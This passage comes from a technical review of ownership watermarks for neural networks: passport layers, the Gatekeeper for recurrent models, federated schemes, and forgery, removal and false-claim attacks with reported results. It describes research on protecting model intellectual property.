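Tan, Wong and Chan tested the Gatekeeper on sorting questions into six types (TREC-6), translating English into French (WMT14), and recognising handwritten digits from a sequence of pixels (SeqMNIST). The figures are for models that also carry a trigger set, and the last column averages over 50 counterfeit keys. Translation scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, and the other scores are percentage accuracies.

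| | No protection | Genuine key | Counterfeit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-6, two-way LSTM | 87.88 | 86.21 | 75.78 |
| TREC-6, two-way GRU | 88.48 | 86.79 | 83.76 |
| WMT14, GRU | 29.33 | 29.15 | 13.62 |
| SeqMNIST, LSTM | 98.38 | 98.18 | 18.37 |
| SeqMNIST, GRU | 98.36 | 97.95 | 21.15 |

A counterfeit key severely reduces performance on the digits, but the GRU loses only three points on the questions, which would be a weak basis for deciding who owns a model. Length probably explains much of this difference, since a digit is a sequence of hundreds of pixels and a question has at most 30 words. The translations fit this explanation. With a counterfeit key, the French for "the technology is there to do it" began correctly with "la technologie" and then went wrong.

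All these models follow a scheme like the passport's V2, so customers receive them without the key. A counterfeit key therefore matters only in a dispute. A thief can leave out the Gatekeeper, and the translation model then scores 29.11. Training took more than twice as long for translation and about four times as long for the question task.

For black-box verification, the trigger set for the questions used ordinary examples with shuffled labels. For example, "When was Ozzy Osbourne born?" was labeled as asking for a description instead of a number. The protected models learned these labels perfectly and kept at least 98% of them after fine-tuning.

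The signature is in the signs of the first hidden state that the key produces, and it also survived fine-tuning without errors. When an attacker trained a second key into a protected model, both the owner's key and the attacker's worked. Tan, Wong and Chan admitted that this is ambiguous and proposed using the signature to resolve it, because changing 40% of its signs cut the translation score from 29.15 to 2.27. But the network computes those signs from the key, and nothing in the design seems to prevent an attacker from training a second signature into the model along with the second key. Both sides could then present a working key and a matching signature. They list full protection against overwriting as future work.

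The captioning key and the Gatekeeper both keep the passport's main idea, that the model should work well only with the right secret, but they apply the secret to the network's memory instead of its scale factors. The GAN method keeps less of this idea. Picture quality depends on the signs, but these are already in the file, so a judge can't test two claimants by running the generator with each one's secret. The method guards against forged keys by having no key, since everyone reads the same signs in the same order.

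### Models that many parties train together

In federated learning, each party trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the weights to a server, which averages them. *FedIPR* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2021) lets every party embed its own mark in the shared model's scale factors. Yang is also an author. Chan is not, but he co-wrote a later overview that presents the scheme (Yang, Huang and colleagues, *Federated Learning with Privacy-preserving and Model IP-right-protection*). Li and colleagues proved that K marks of N bits each can fit into M channels without conflict if KN is no larger than M and the parties' keys are mathematically independent. However, each party reads its mark with a private table of numbers, so the scheme has the same flaw as the weight watermark.

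*FedSOV*, by Fan, Yang and others, again without Chan, makes the table public and replaces the separate marks with a single hash, a short code computed from all the parties' public keys. A party proves ownership by signing the judge's message with the matching private key. The hash stays the same length however many parties join. As the number of parties grew in tests with 100 bits per party, FedIPR's detection rate fell towards 50%, no better than guessing, while FedSOV's stayed above 99%. The signature prevents a forger from finding a second claim in the unchanged model, but it can't by itself stop a thief from retraining the model to carry a hash of their own key.

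## How other researchers tested the passport claims

Other groups first tested how much passports reduce a model's accuracy. V2 and V3 need group normalisation, but many image classifiers use batch normalisation. In *Passport-aware Normalization for Deep Model Protection*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) measured accuracy when the owner keeps batch normalisation. With two-branch passports, the customer's copy of ResNet-18, which runs without a passport, fell from 95.15% to 21.99% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

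### Repairing the accuracy

Zhang and colleagues made two changes. They gave each branch its own running averages, and they put a small two-layer network between the passport and the scale factor:

γ = w₂ᵀ g(w₁ᵀ Avg(W ∗ P_γ))

Here w₁ and w₂ are the small network's weights and g is a simple non-linear function. The filters W no longer have to produce usable scale factors on their own. The signature is still in the signs of Avg(W ∗ P_γ), taken before the small network is applied.

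With passports in every normalisation layer, ResNet-18 now reached 94.25% accuracy without the passport and 93.66% with it. Almost all of the improvement came from the separate averages, which alone gave 94.04% and 93.56%. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy loss shrank to 0.4 points when the researchers put passports in only the last three normalisation layers.

Xu, Cui and Chang (2025), in *CHIP*, later compared both methods on AlexNet, averaging accuracy over four image datasets and both kinds of normalisation. Unprotected networks averaged 67.79%. The original two-branch passport method averaged 60.23% without the passport (the customer's copy) and 63.57% with it. The repaired version averaged 67.49% without the passport and 66.28% with it. The original method's averages somewhat understate its accuracy with group normalisation, since half of the runs used batch normalisation. With group normalisation,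 the customer's copy averaged 64.8%, against 66.5% for an unprotected network. With batch normalisation, it averaged 55.7%, against 69.1%.

Zhang and colleagues also reported that their version was harder to forge. An insider who changed 10% of the signs on ResNet-18 kept 55.73% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the original method but only 6.21% with theirs. As in 2019, the result showed that particular searches had failed.

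### Forging a passport with a tenth of the data

In 2023, Chen and colleagues found a search that lets a forger give the network a different signature while keeping nearly the same accuracy. The forger has the network's design, its filters and up to 10% of the training pictures, but lacks the passport, the scale factors and the biases. The forger can tell which layers are passport layers because their scale factors and biases are missing.

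The obstacle is that scale factors rarely change sign during training. Chen and colleagues therefore passed all the scale factors of a layer through a small added network:

γ″ = γ + W₂ᵀ LReLU(W₁ᵀγ + b₁) + b₂

The LReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The forger freezes the filters and trains γ, the biases and the added network. The layer uses γ″ as its scale factors.

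A simplified case with one channel shows why this helps. Suppose that lowering a scale factor of 0.05 would reduce the loss, and that each training step lowers it by 0.01. It then reaches zero in five steps. Now suppose the scale factor is γ + ah + b, still starting at 0.05, with h fixed at 2. The same step lowers γ and b by 0.01 each. It lowers a by 0.02, because h doubles the effect of a on the scale factor, so ah falls by 0.04. The scale factor therefore falls by 0.06 in one step and changes sign, from 0.05 to −0.01.

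A higher learning rate would do the same in this example, but the real block also links the channels. Each hidden unit receives every scale factor in the layer and contributes to every new one, so training can change several signs together when changing any one alone would hurt accuracy. The experiments support this explanation. When Chen and colleagues gave each channel a separate block, the forged passport for AlexNet reached only 82.49% accuracy, and 28% of its signature bits differed from the owner's. With the shared block, it reached 88.20%, and 80% of the bits differed.

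The forger needs few pictures because the frozen filters are already trained and the added block is small. For a layer with 256 channels, the block has about 17,000 weights, while the filters in AlexNet's last convolution have almost 590,000. After training, the forger can keep the resulting scale factors and discard the block.

These are the results on CIFAR-10. In the last two rows, the forger's pictures come from CIFAR-10 but were not used to train the model.

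| | Passport layers | Forger's pictures | Accuracy, genuine | Accuracy, forged | Signature bits that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 5 | 5,000 | 88.88% | 88.20% | 80.30% |
| ResNet-18 | 18 | 5,000 | 94.81% | 92.11% | 46.79% |
| ResNet-18, separate pictures | 10 | 10,000 | 93.12% | 92.17% | 91.77% |
| ResNet-18, separate pictures | 10 | 2,000 | 93.12% | 85.67% | 93.44% |

A random signature would differ from the owner's in about half its bits. Chen and colleagues don't explain why some of the forged signatures differ in many more than that. All four forgeries stay within the tolerances that Fan and colleagues set, 3% for AlexNet and 20% for ResNet-18. Proposition 2 therefore doesn't protect these networks, even if it covers only passports with a different signature.

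The original search also looks weak in hindsight. Fan and colleagues trained ResNet-18's scale factors and biases directly and reached 35% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues used the same method with a tenth of the data and reached 70.73%, or 73.26% with the added block, compared with 75.05% for the genuine passport. The comparison is only suggestive, because the networks had passports in different places and direct training may simply have recovered the owner's signs.

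The attack worked less well on Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs in 256 categories. Accuracy fell from 54.34% to 52.23% with passports in the last five layers of ResNet-18, and from 55.43% to 47.85% with passports in the last ten. A strict judge might reject the attacker's claim because of the larger drop.

Such a judge could also ask for the passport behind the forged scale factors. The forger can work one out in most layers, but may not be able to in the first. With three colour channels and 3×3 filters, the passport's average patch has only 27 numbers, too few to produce every possible set of 64 scale factors.

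In V2 and V3, the forger may not need any pictures. The stolen copy contains ordinary scale factors and biases that already work, and a passport that reproduces them would give full accuracy. The forger couldn't choose the signature, but nothing would make its signs match the owner's.

### When the forger holds the real passport

A forger could get the genuine passport from a former employee who took it, or from a public hearing where the owner presented it. Liu, Weng and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Trapdoor Normalization with Irreversible Ownership Verification*. The forger freezes the model, adds noise to the genuine passport, and trains the noisy copy to differ as much as possible from the original while keeping the accuracy and the signature.

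This is easy because many passports give the same scale factors. A filter with weights (0.2, −0.1, 0.4) gives 0.5 for both the patch (1, 1, 1) and the patch (1, 5, 2). In a real layer, the forger can vary thousands of numbers in this way.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with group normalisation was 93.68% accurate with the forged passport and 93.72% accurate with the genuine one. The forged passport also matched every signature bit. Xu and colleagues repeated the attack with 30% of the training data. For the original method on AlexNet with CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.45% with their forged passport and 89.50% with the genuine one, and the forged passport again matched every signature bit.

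These forgeries carry the owner's signature so, as in the 2019 insider test, they help a thief only if that signature doesn't spell out the owner's name.

### Tying the signature to the passport

Liu, Weng and colleagues responded by computing the signature from the passport with a one-way hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of bits. Changing the file slightly changes about half of the bits, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to a file. The owner hashes the passport before training, then trains the model so that its signs match the hash. In a dispute, the judge hashes the passport the claimant presents and compares the hash with the signs in the model. The noise that makes a forged passport look different also changes its hash, so the hash no longer matches the signs.

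Trapdoor Normalization's developers put the chance of a forger matching 90% of a 320-bit signature by luck at no more than 4 × 10⁻⁵¹, provided the forger does not alter the model. The method adds less than half as much training time as the earlier passports because its two branches share the calculations up to the first passport layer. However, the owner can no longer choose a readable signature.

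In *Steganographic Passport* (2024), Cui, Meng and colleagues tested a forger who has stolen both branches and 10% of the training data. The forger uses a version of the attack by Chen and colleagues to fit the model to the hash of a new passport. Against Trapdoor Normalization, the forged passport matched every bit in four of eight combinations of network and image dataset. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, it also kept 94.24% accuracy, against 94.68% for the genuine passport, so the hash did not prevent that forgery. On CIFAR-100, the forger lost about nine points of accuracy.

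Cui and colleagues kept the hash and added a way to license the model to new customers without retraining it. The owner makes a copy of the passport with a hidden picture that identifies the customer, and can later recover the picture with a secret key. They also trained the two branches to behave almost identically, and their judge rejects a claim if the branches' accuracies differ by 0.05 points or more.

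The forged passport still matched every bit in three of the eight cases. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, it reached 92.87% accuracy, compared with 94.70% for the ordinary branch, so only the comparison between branches exposed it. A thief willing to lose two points of accuracy could probably close that gap by copying the forged branch's scale factors and biases into the ordinary branch. The defence also depends on the network's activation function, since the forger kept 91.93% accuracy with LeakyReLU but only 17.76% with a sigmoid.

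*CHIP*, from the same research group in Singapore, uses a chameleon hash, which takes a passport and a number called a certificate. Anyone can compute the hash, but only the holder of a secret key can find a certificate that makes a different passport produce the same hash. The owner can therefore give each customer a different passport and a slightly different model while using one signature for all of them.

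This restores the control over use that V2 lacked. Xu and colleagues made five customer versions of a ResNet-18, and each fell below 21% accuracy with another customer's passport. A customer can still resell the model together with its passport, but the owner can then tell who leaked it. The protected networks took 3.4 to 3.7 times as long to train as ordinary ones and about a third longer to run.

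A forger who had the real passport matched only about half the bits in *CHIP*'s hash check, no better than chance, and AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 82.36%. But Xu and colleagues tested only random passports and altered copies of a real one. They didn't run the added-block attack, which had beaten the plain hash in some cases.

### Does the signature survive retraining?

The same papers reran the removal attacks, with conflicting results. The clearest case is a ResNet-18 with group normalisation that moves from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. Fan and colleagues had reported 100% signature detection. These are the later results for their method:

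| Tested by | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 before | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 after | Signature detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Weng and colleagues | 72.55% | 91.11% | 100% |
| Cui and colleagues | 72.19% | 90.98% | 99.45% |
| Xu and colleagues | 68.19% | 84.82% | 88.87% |

All three teams retrained for 100 passes through the data at the same learning rate, so those settings don't explain the gap. They placed the passports in somewhat different layers. The model that Xu and colleagues protected was also about four points less accurate than the others before the attack, although their unprotected network had normal accuracy. Their copy of the method may have differed from the original, and 88.87% is weak evidence that the signature is fragile.

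Each team was also testing a competitor to its own method. On ResNet-18, Xu and colleagues reported average detection of 83.51% for the original passport and 98.95% for *CHIP*. They didn't simply favour their own work, because on AlexNet they reported a slightly higher rate for the original, 98.93% against 98.01%. Teams also disagree about newer methods. Liu, Weng and colleagues reported 100% detection for Trapdoor Normalization in the case shown in the table, while Cui and colleagues measured 73.87%. A test by researchers without a method of their own would help settle these disagreements.

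Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) ran such a test on other watermarks in *SoK*. They tested eleven schemes, including those by Uchida's and Adi's teams, against a large set of removal attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and let the attacker and defender each choose their best settings. Every scheme failed against at least one attack, but removing all the watermarks took a combination of attacks.

These researchers didn't test passports, but one of their attacks, model extraction, is a particular concern for passports. The thief trains a new network to imitate the stolen one's outputs. The passport's signature depends on the network's filters, and a network trained from scratch would have different filters.

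### Registering a mark in advance

A hash links a passport to a signature, but doesn't show which of two claimants had theirs first. A dated deposit, like the one Adi and colleagues had required for trigger sets, shows who was first. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) conclude in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that such deposits defeat forged watermarks in general.

But dates don't protect an honest developer from a false accusation. Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe an accuser who slightly alters pictures so that they are likely to fool any model trained for the same task. The accuser registers them as a trigger set and waits for someone else to release a model. That model then gives the registered answers even though nobody stole anything. The attack succeeded against all five schemes they tested and against a commercial image recognition service run by Amazon. *FIT-Print*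 (2025) reports the same weakness in fingerprinting methods, which look for distinctive behaviour in a finished model instead of adding a mark.

This attack doesn't cover marks in the weights, so it doesn't apply directly to the passport, but it does apply to the trigger set in V3, which the owner uses to justify a demand for the weights. A judge who grants that demand too readily could force an innocent company to hand over its model.

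Li, Wang and Liew (2021), in *Regulating Ownership Verification for Deep Neural Networks*, compare two ways of running the register, a central notary and a network of volunteers who check claims and vote. The notary is simpler, but its decisions count only among people who trust it, and one break-in compromises every claim. A volunteer network avoids that single point of failure, but each volunteer has to download the whole model to check a mark in its weights.

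Checking a mark in public reveals it, so a thief can then remove it from a copy. Li, Wang and Liew call this a spoil attack and found almost all existing schemes vulnerable to it. They suggest embedding several marks and revealing one per dispute, but this only postpones the problem. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) reviewed more than 190 contributions in *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* and judged that the field was still in its infancy.

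### Larger models

The passport tests described here used small networks, mostly image classifiers of a kind already old in 2019. Language models use a different design, the transformer, which normally has no convolutional filters from which to compute scale factors. The lack of filters isn't a barrier in principle, since Liu, Weng and colleagues got their version to work on graph networks, which have none either.

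Recent ownership checks for larger models use other methods. Examples include the 2025 watermark for language models that requires an unmarked original from both parties, and GuardVLA, from *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). GuardVLA protects models that use camera images and written instructions to control robots. To check a suspect model, the owner uses private components to replace the part that passes image information to the internal language model and the part that normally produces the robot's movements. The model then outputs probabilities that indicate whether the watermark is present.

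As in V2, customers never see the private components, and the owner needs access to the inside of the suspect model. If the claimant supplies some of the components that produce the evidence, the judge needs to know whether a rival could train such components for a model that isn't theirs. Chen and colleagues raised this question for passports, and it applies to this check too.
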